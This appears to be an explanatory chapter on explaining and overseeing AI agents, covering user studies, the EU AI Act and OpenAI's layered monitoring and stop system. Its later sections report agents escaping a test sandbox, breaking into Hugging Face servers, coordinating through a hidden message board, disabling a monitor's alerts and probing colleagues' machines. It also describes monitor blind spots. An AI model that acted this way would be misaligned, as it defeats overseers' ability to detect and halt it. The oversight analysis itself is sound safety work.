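Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on the same task. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people recruited online a moment from the game with an explanation of what an agent would do, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of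 explanation, then rated how well they had understood it from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

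Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Only the videos beat that for all four goals, but their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts. The forecasts worked well for one goal, losing a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The best method used recordings of the agent's past, which is encouraging for history-based explanation. But a video shows many actions in a row, and a person can often work out an agent's goal by watching it for a while. The study had no group that watched randomly chosen videos, so we can't tell how much searching for a similar situation helped. Towers had also helped develop three of the four methods, all except the heat maps.

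The ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing an explanation. People felt they understood the one-sentence description almost as well as the videos, but they did little better than guessing with it. They rated the forecasts lowest, although these came second for accuracy.

Confidence in single answers was not much more reliable. Across all four methods, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct. For the one-sentence description, only 21% of the answers people were very confident about were correct. Confidence did rise with accuracy for the videos, so it may be least reliable when an explanation sounds clear but contains little relevant to the question.

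The participants were members of the public who spent a median of 14 minutes on the survey, and several said they found the instructions or explanations confusing. The study checked their understanding at the start of each part but not their attention later. Developers who know their agent would probably do better, but Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with different tasks also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident.

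Satisfaction ratings can't show that people have understood the agent, because someone who has misunderstood it may be just as satisfied. The ratings are still useful because they can reveal that people dislike a dashboard or can't work out how to use it, in which case they will probably avoid it.

### Answers from a chatbot

A chatbot lets people ask about an agent in their own words and follow up on anything unclear. Andreas Metzger, Jone Bartel and Jan Laufer describe an early one, Chat4XAI, in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023). It used OpenAI's ChatGPT with specially written prompts, whereas developers of earlier dialogue systems had to work out the possible questions and answers in advance. Chat4XAI also drew on XRL-DINE's output, which gave ChatGPT actual values from the agent to put into words.

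The researchers evaluated the fidelity and stability of the chatbot's explanations on one example of an adaptive service. Fidelity means that an explanation matches how the agent decided, and stability means that the chatbot gives consistent explanations. Stability alone is of little use, because if the supervisor asked about step 4 ten times and the chatbot always answered that the robot takes turns, its explanation would be perfectly stable but wrong. Unstable answers are still a warning sign, even when nobody knows how the agent decided, since two conflicting explanations of the same decision can't both be right.

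One language model and one service are a narrow basis for conclusions about chatbots in general. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) make this point about several studies, including the one on Chat4XAI, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They had several language models explain the actions of agents that balance a pole or land a spacecraft. Each prompt contained the state, the action, background on the task and an estimate of how much each part of the state had influenced the agent. They scored the explanations for soundness (correct logic) and fidelity (agreement with those estimates).

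Simply asking a model to reason step by step often produced errors. Having it criticise and rewrite its explanation several times improved the soundness of larger models' explanations by an average of 23% and their fidelity by 17%. Smaller models gained more from extra training on example explanations, which improved soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

A high fidelity score here doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the estimates of influence may be wrong. The software that chose among the rewritten versions also awarded up to two points for fluent writing. Rewarding fluency makes sense for readability, but it could favour an explanation that is more convincing without being more accurate.

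Chatbots can also make the cause hard to find by giving a long answer. *WatChat* (2024) compared explanations of puzzling behaviour in computer programs. Human-written explanations averaged 272 characters and 6% were incorrect, while GPT-4's averaged 1,343 characters and 35% were incorrect. Explanations from the paper's own system averaged 297 characters, and none were incorrect because its design rules out incorrect explanations. Language models have improved greatly since then, so GPT-4's error rate is out of date, but the difference in length still matters to a reader who wants one or two causes.

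It may be safer to have the language model choose a tool and let the tool find the answer. *TalkToAgent* (2025) works roughly like this. It matches a person's question to one of several explanation methods, such as a comparison with a different action, and returns a chart with a written interpretation. For a stored history, the tool could be a database query, which the supervisor should still be able to see.

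### Who has tested history-based explanations?

Tests with users are still uncommon. Milani and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in 2022 and found user studies in only 12 (24%). In a later version of their survey, cited by Towers and colleagues, the figure is 16 of 74 (22%). If the later version kept all the original papers, only 4 of the 25 new ones included a user study. According to Towers and colleagues, more papers now give people tasks with right and wrong answers, but such papers are still few. The evaluation tools in EARL, which came out in August 2026, only calculate scores and keep logs.

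The evidence for ETeMoX comes from tests by its own developers, who measured disk space, running time and system performance on the backup network and the drones. They wrote the queries and interpreted the answers themselves, and didn't test whether anyone else could understand an agent better with ETeMoX than with an ordinary log. Chat4XAI's fidelity and stability results also come from the people who built it.

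An outside reader might have caught the drone researchers' mistake about handovers, for example by ranking the three algorithms first from the explanation and then from the counts.

A proper test wouldn't need many participants. Researchers could plant a fault in a simulated drone, give one group the raw log and another the temporal graph with its queries, and compare how many people in each group find the fault. If 50% of people would find it with the log and 80% with the graph, a study with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

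## Using the record to oversee and correct the agent

Human oversight means people being able to notice, understand and correct what an AI system does, and a monitor helps mainly with noticing and understanding. A supervisor who knows exactly why a robot made a mistake may still be unable to prevent the next one, because the explanation came too late, the robot has no stop button, or the supervisor lacks the authority to stop it.

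### What the person in charge needs

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively. Two are epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and the situation, and causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens. The others are self-control, which someone having a seizure would lack, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly.

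| Condition | For the corridor robot's supervisor | What a monitor can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing that the last trip through A went badly and what the robot will probably do next | Most of it, through alerts, history and explanations |
| Causal power | Being able to close a corridor or stop the robot | Nothing, unless developers add controls |
| Self-control | Being awake and not busy with ten other alarms | A little, by raising fewer false alarms |
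| Fitting intentions | Being willing to stop a bad trip even if deliveries run late | Very little, although a log of interventions lets others check |

Time matters too. A supervisor with a stop button has no causal power over a trip that ended before the alert arrived.

Power and knowledge also seem to affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which some participants had a meaningful choice about what to do and others didn't. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from what they knew, but the result should still worry a company that expects its overseers to take responsibility. Giving someone a dashboard but no way to act on it may let the company blame that person for failures without making the system any safer.

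People's willingness to oversee an agent well depends partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers can't stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly. But people may be more willing if they find the work meaningful and can become good at it. Dismissing false alarms all day gives them neither meaningful work nor a chance to improve.

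### A backup network that kept losing packets

In *History-Aware Explanations* (2022), Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues tested the third level of their roadmap, in which a person uses the history to steer a running system. They again used the simulated data-backup network, which copies data between servers.

The network's energy-saving layout uses just enough links to reach every server, which also gives better performance, while its more reliable layout has spare links. The network chooses between them by estimating the probability that it is meeting each of three goals and weighting these estimates by priority. The target probabilities were at least 0.8 for keeping costs low, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. Experts set the starting priorities, which favoured the energy-saving layout.

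The simulation ran for 1,000 time slices. For the first 323, the network generally met all three targets, and the researchers regarded the few readings below them as normal noise. At slice 324 it began losing data packets one after another, as a real network might after a switch or a power supply failed. Reliability fell below its target and mostly stayed there, but the network kept choosing the energy-saving layout because its priorities still suited the earlier conditions.

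A screen showed a developer how the three estimates had changed over time, along with their averages, their targets and the layout in use. One low reading could have been noise, but the history showed that reliability had been low for hundreds of slices while the layout stayed the same.

At slice 646 the developer decided to raise the priority of reliability. The software displayed a short text about how relevant this change would be, and the developer then confirmed the change. Reliability rose, and its average began to meet the target. The other two estimates fell slightly but stayed above their targets.

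The network had run with unsuitable priorities for 322 slices, almost a third of the simulation. At the speed of the 2020 test, that would be about six minutes. The study doesn't measure how quickly someone not expecting a fault would have noticed it.

The choice of average could also delay a person's response. The query printed in the paper averages every stored estimate since the start, so good early results hide a recent decline. Suppose reliability averaged 0.92 for 323 slices and then dropped to 0.85. The overall average would fall below 0.9 only after another 130 slices, whereas an average of the last 20 slices would do so after 6. The developer could see the decline in the plotted readings before an alarm based on the overall average went off.

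The evidence that the intervention worked is a comparison of the slices before and after it. Reliability would have risen anyway if the simulated packet losses had happened to fall around slice 646. The researchers could have tested this by rerunning the simulation with the same random numbers and unchanged priorities.

The people who tried out the screen were members of the research team who had developed the network, and they knew what the plots meant and which layout would help. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues acknowledge this threat to the study's validity and planned further tests with standard questionnaires on usefulness and ease of use. The study shows that a person can use the history and the controls to correct this system, but it did not test how well an ordinary operator would do so.

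A fixed rule could also have corrected this fault, for example by giving reliability a higher priority whenever it stayed low for 50 slices. A person is more useful when the right response depends on information the network doesn't have. For example, the lost packets might belong to an old archive that nobody needs, and saving energy might matter more that week.

### Effectors and who may use them

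The effectors in this study were a plus button and a minus button for changing the priorities. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues distinguish effectors that influence planning, for example by changing a priority, from those that select an action directly, as when a passenger in a self-driving car overrides the car's reasoning and chooses a road.

A correction to a learning agent may not last. Suppose the supervisor wants the corridor robot to avoid A and sets its rating of A to 0. The robot rates B at 6, so at first it goes through B. But it still explores now and then, and if each trip through A earns 8, three trips raise A's rating to 4, then 6, then 7, and the robot prefers A again. Closing corridor A in the robot's software would keep the robot out only until somebody reopened it. To change the preference itself, the supervisor would have to change the reward, perhaps by subtracting 5 points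 from every trip through A, and then wait for the robot to learn.

The monitor also has to log every intervention. After step 8 of the earlier example, the robot rates A at 7.625 and B at 6. If the supervisor sends it through B, the trace will contain a choice of the lower-rated corridor, and the exploration pattern will match it. Someone who reads the trace later will attribute the supervisor's decision to chance. For the 2022 study, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues therefore extended their trace schema to record whether the system or a human made each decision and observation. The record also protects the supervisor by showing what they did and what information was available to them.

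The 2022 design also checks the person before accepting a correction. It uses the existing opportunity-willingness-capability model, which estimates how much a person can contribute to a task.

| Part | What the model considers | Values required in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Current activity, location, access to the controls | Monitoring the system, at the workstation, with access |
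| Willingness | Confidence, attention, stress, stamina | High confidence, attention and stamina, low stress |
| Capability | Experience, support | High experience, with support available |

If the values meet the requirements, the system accepts the change. Otherwise it should issue a warning. In the experiment, the researchers assumed all nine values were ideal. They didn't measure anyone's attention or stress, and left the effects of less favourable conditions to future work.

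The check makes sense for a change of priorities that can wait until the next shift, but it could be dangerous if an emergency stop depended on it. A person who has just seen a robot drive towards a staircase will probably be stressed and may be the only one there. Developers should let almost anyone stop a machine and keep the stricter check for changes to its later behaviour.

### When an explanation is worth the wait

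Reading an explanation takes time, during which the system either waits or carries on with a possible mistake. The human operator may also make a bad judgement. In *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, including the delay. Their software estimates the probabilities of different outcomes and offers an explanation only when it expects the overall result to improve. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) study when to explain in systems where the operator also makes physical changes that software can't.

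In a simplified version of the calculation, one in ten of a robot's planned trips is a mistake that would lose 100 points, and stopping a good trip loses 10 points. The supervisor sees each plan before the robot sets off.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trips stopped | 40% | 80% |
| Good trips stopped | 10% | 5% |

The explanation saves 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 points per trip by helping the reader catch more mistakes, and 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points by helping them avoid unnecessary stops, for a total of 4.45 points. If it takes 30 seconds to read and each second of delay subtracts 0.1 points, the delay subtracts 3 points and the explanation is worth reading. At 0.2 points per second, the delay subtracts 6 points and the robot should leave without the explanation.

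The supervisor can still benefit at the higher delay penalty by reading only some explanations. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of trips as unusual, and these include 80% of the mistakes. If the supervisor reads explanations only for these trips, the average loss from delay falls to 1.2 points per trip, while the saving falls only to about 3.3. Using event patterns to decide when to show explanations can therefore make them worthwhile.

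The calculation also assumes that explanations improve people's judgement. If a persuasive explanation led the supervisor to stop 30% of bad trips instead of 40%, the result would be 1 point worse per trip, even if reading the explanation took no time.

### Catching errors or accepting them

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect output from an AI system. Most evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance comes from systems that advise people on single decisions, so it applies only indirectly to agents that act on their own.

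A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA tested both sound and faulty AI systems. It asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with breathing problems. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

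| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 |
| Sound predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, and even that gain could have been due to chance. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray is a clue that something is wrong, but most clinicians evidently didn't use it.

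Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance. This happened when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people gained little from it.

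When people see the AI's answer also matters. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues made some participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who received a recommendation and an explanation together. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

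Explanations built from a history can be easy to check. A reader can confirm "The last trip through A earned 2" with one glance at the log. They would have to read the whole trace to check "The agent considered the customer's interests throughout", and most people will probably just accept it. An explainer should therefore prefer statements that refer to a particular step, and open that step when the reader clicks on the statement.

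Overall accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that people always find the right answer when they reject a wrong recommendation and always end up wrong when they reject a right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
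| Correct final decisions | 76 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

With the explanations, the person decides eight more cases correctly overall but misses four more of the AI's mistakes. That may be acceptable for an adviser that recommends films, but not for an agent whose mistakes delete files. Researchers who test oversight should report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

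In a study of Atlas, a tool that displays a long agent run as a tree, 14 participants reported a much lower workload with Atlas than with an ordinary chat window. Suh and colleagues collected ratings but didn't plant errors for people to find, so the lower workload could mean that checking had become easier or that people had checked less.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes parts of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether somebody should get a loan. Many agents fall outside this group, as one that writes code for a software company usually will.

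Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. A small robot can easily store six months of records, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes at the earlier figure of 9 megabytes a day for one decision every ten seconds.

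Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

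The organisation using the system must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Together, these duties cover knowledge and power fairly well. Willingness and attention are harder to legislate for, and a warning about over-reliance will do little if people respond to explanations as the clinicians did.

Article 86 gives some people affected by a high-risk system's decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law doesn't require the logs to be detailed enough to produce such an explanation. A log with the time, input and result of each decision might satisfy Article 12 but omit the alternatives the system considered, which are usually needed to answer a "why" question.

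None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as lifts. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned.

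### Reading the records of agents that work for hours

The researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed leave agents to work for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. They typically spend half an hour to two hours or more working out what happened in a run. That is manageable for a person with one agent, but not for a company with thousands.

Zheng and Yang estimate how much text a very large site could produce. They assume a million H100 chips, Nvidia processors that together draw about a gigawatt of power, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. Coding agents read about 50 tokens for every one they write, because each request repeats the earlier conversation. At four bytes per token, that comes to 35 petabytes a day, or 35 million gigabytes. Zheng and Yang compressed their own data twentyfold by removing the repetition. The same compression here would leave about 1.8 petabytes a day, still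 far more than people could read.

OpenAI therefore has software read the records first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish, describe the system as it stood in October 2026:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms.
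2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent goes through the full history, reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, further software compares the transcript with network logs and other data before it decides whether to alert a person.

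OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model checks this activity directly, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. The check at each summary is well timed because a summary can remove an instruction that the agent later breaks.

Several stages of review are necessary because serious problems are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an unauthorised action, and a reviewer catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, it will flag 95 real cases and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 1% of its alerts will be real. If a second reviewer keeps 95% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, people will receive about 90 real cases and 100 harmless ones, which they can work through. However, the two reviewers together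 will miss about ten real cases instead of five, and more if both rely on the same clue.

OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass as harmless. If the probes can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, each case of it has a 5% chance of being reviewed. The chance that at least one case is reviewed is 64% with 20 cases and reaches 95% with 59. The sample is therefore a good way to discover frequent misbehaviour that the probes miss, but it is unlikely to catch a single dangerous act.

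People read only a tiny fraction of the runs. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier version of the system examined tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to people for review, and many of these came from deliberate tests. If there were 20 million runs, spending five minutes reading each one would have taken about 1,400 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, for those five months. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring but not a very hard test, since employees tend to report behaviour visible enough for a person to notice.

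A company could learn more by having people read a random sample of runs that raised no alert. This can show that serious problems are uncommon, but it can't rule them out. If people read 300 runs and find nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1%, which would be 200,000 runs in 20 million.

Monitoring at this scale takes a fair amount of computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

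Zheng and Yang note that a sequence of actions can be unsafe even when each action looks acceptable, and that OpenAI introduced monitoring of whole trajectories for this reason. When OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent found that a resource had disappeared, logged in to other machines belonging to its owner, and tried without success to log in to those of other employees. Each login attempt might pass as routine troubleshooting, but together they show the agent searching where it had no good reason to look.

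### From an alert to a halt

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that detecting a problem quickly does not ensure that it is stopped quickly. During training, a model found a gap in the restrictions on its test environment and reached a chatbot on the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run then failed to stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether it should stop. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

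It took 18 minutes to notice the problem, and most of the delay came afterwards. A better explanation or a clear rule about who decides might have settled the confusion. In August, OpenAI had set itself a rule of this kind. According to Help Net Security, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default, so nobody has to prove that something is wrong before acting. The rule still allows about an hour, and an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 360 calls in that time.

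OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how the system, called Control Room, works. Each job gets an identifier when it starts. When the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitor marks its identifier as terminated, and Control Room refuses all its later requests. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request with Control Room.

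This effector is useful because it doesn't depend on the job's own code. Researchers change that code all the time, and a stop command inside it could easily break. Every job has to get its model output through the same software, so OpenAI can put the control there. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. This is safer, but it means a fault in one program can stop all the research that depends on it.

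The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job, whether a person makes it or it is made automatically. In the September incident, Control Room would have removed any delay in carrying out that decision, but staff would still have had to agree on whether to stop the job.

### What stays out of reach

A monitor can only help explain behaviour that it has data on. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the tests where this began. The agents also coordinated through a makeshift message board inside a tool for storing software packages, where few people would have thought to look for messages.

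OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the recorded behaviour, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors, so the replay doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one. Comparing transcripts with network logs, as the fourth stage of OpenAI's system does, is probably the best defence against unknown channels, because a message has to travel through some system even if the agent's record omits it.

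Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. A payment or an email may be impossible to recall within a second, and a program that the agent has already started may keep running after its model stops producing output. Such actions have to be checked before they happen, for instance by asking a person to approve them. But someone who receives 200 requests a day and has approved every one for a month is unlikely to read the next one carefully, so developers should reserve approvals for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

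Privacy limits how much a monitor should keep. A full record of a customer-service agent contains everything the agent read, including names, addresses and complaints. A postcode a customer gives once may appear in every later request and in the summaries, and deleting it means finding every copy. The opportunity-willingness-capability check raises a similar problem for staff, because checking whether an operator is attentive and calm requires monitoring the operator as well as the machine.

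The need to delete data also conflicts with protection against tampering. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this to an internal monitor during two coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI had already recommended, in September 2026, keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can alter an entry after saving it (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, The Indian Express). But a company that can't alter an entry also can't remove a customer's address from it. One way round this is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and destroy the key when the company has to delete them, which leaves the entry intact but makes the details unreadable.

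Write-once storage protects entries after they arrive, but it doesn't help if an agent switches off the logging or sends a false message. The monitor should therefore run under an account the agent has no permission to change, and it should raise an alarm when messages stop arriving or step numbers are missing.

Finally, the people who make the decisions rarely see the raw record. They read an alert that one model wrote about another, after several other models flagged the case. If all these models share a weakness, it also affects the people's decisions. The alert may also draw on the agent's written reasoning, which training can distort. A reviewer who reads the relevant steps and forms a view before reading the alert is less exposed to these problems, for the reason Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests, but this takes longer and people are likely to dislike it.

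A company can measure how often its reviewers miss violations by mixing runs with known violations into their work, just as researchers plant faults to test explanations. If reviewers approve six of 20 such runs, they are missing roughly 30%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If they approve 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%, and the company would know it needs a better summary, a slower pace or more reviewers.
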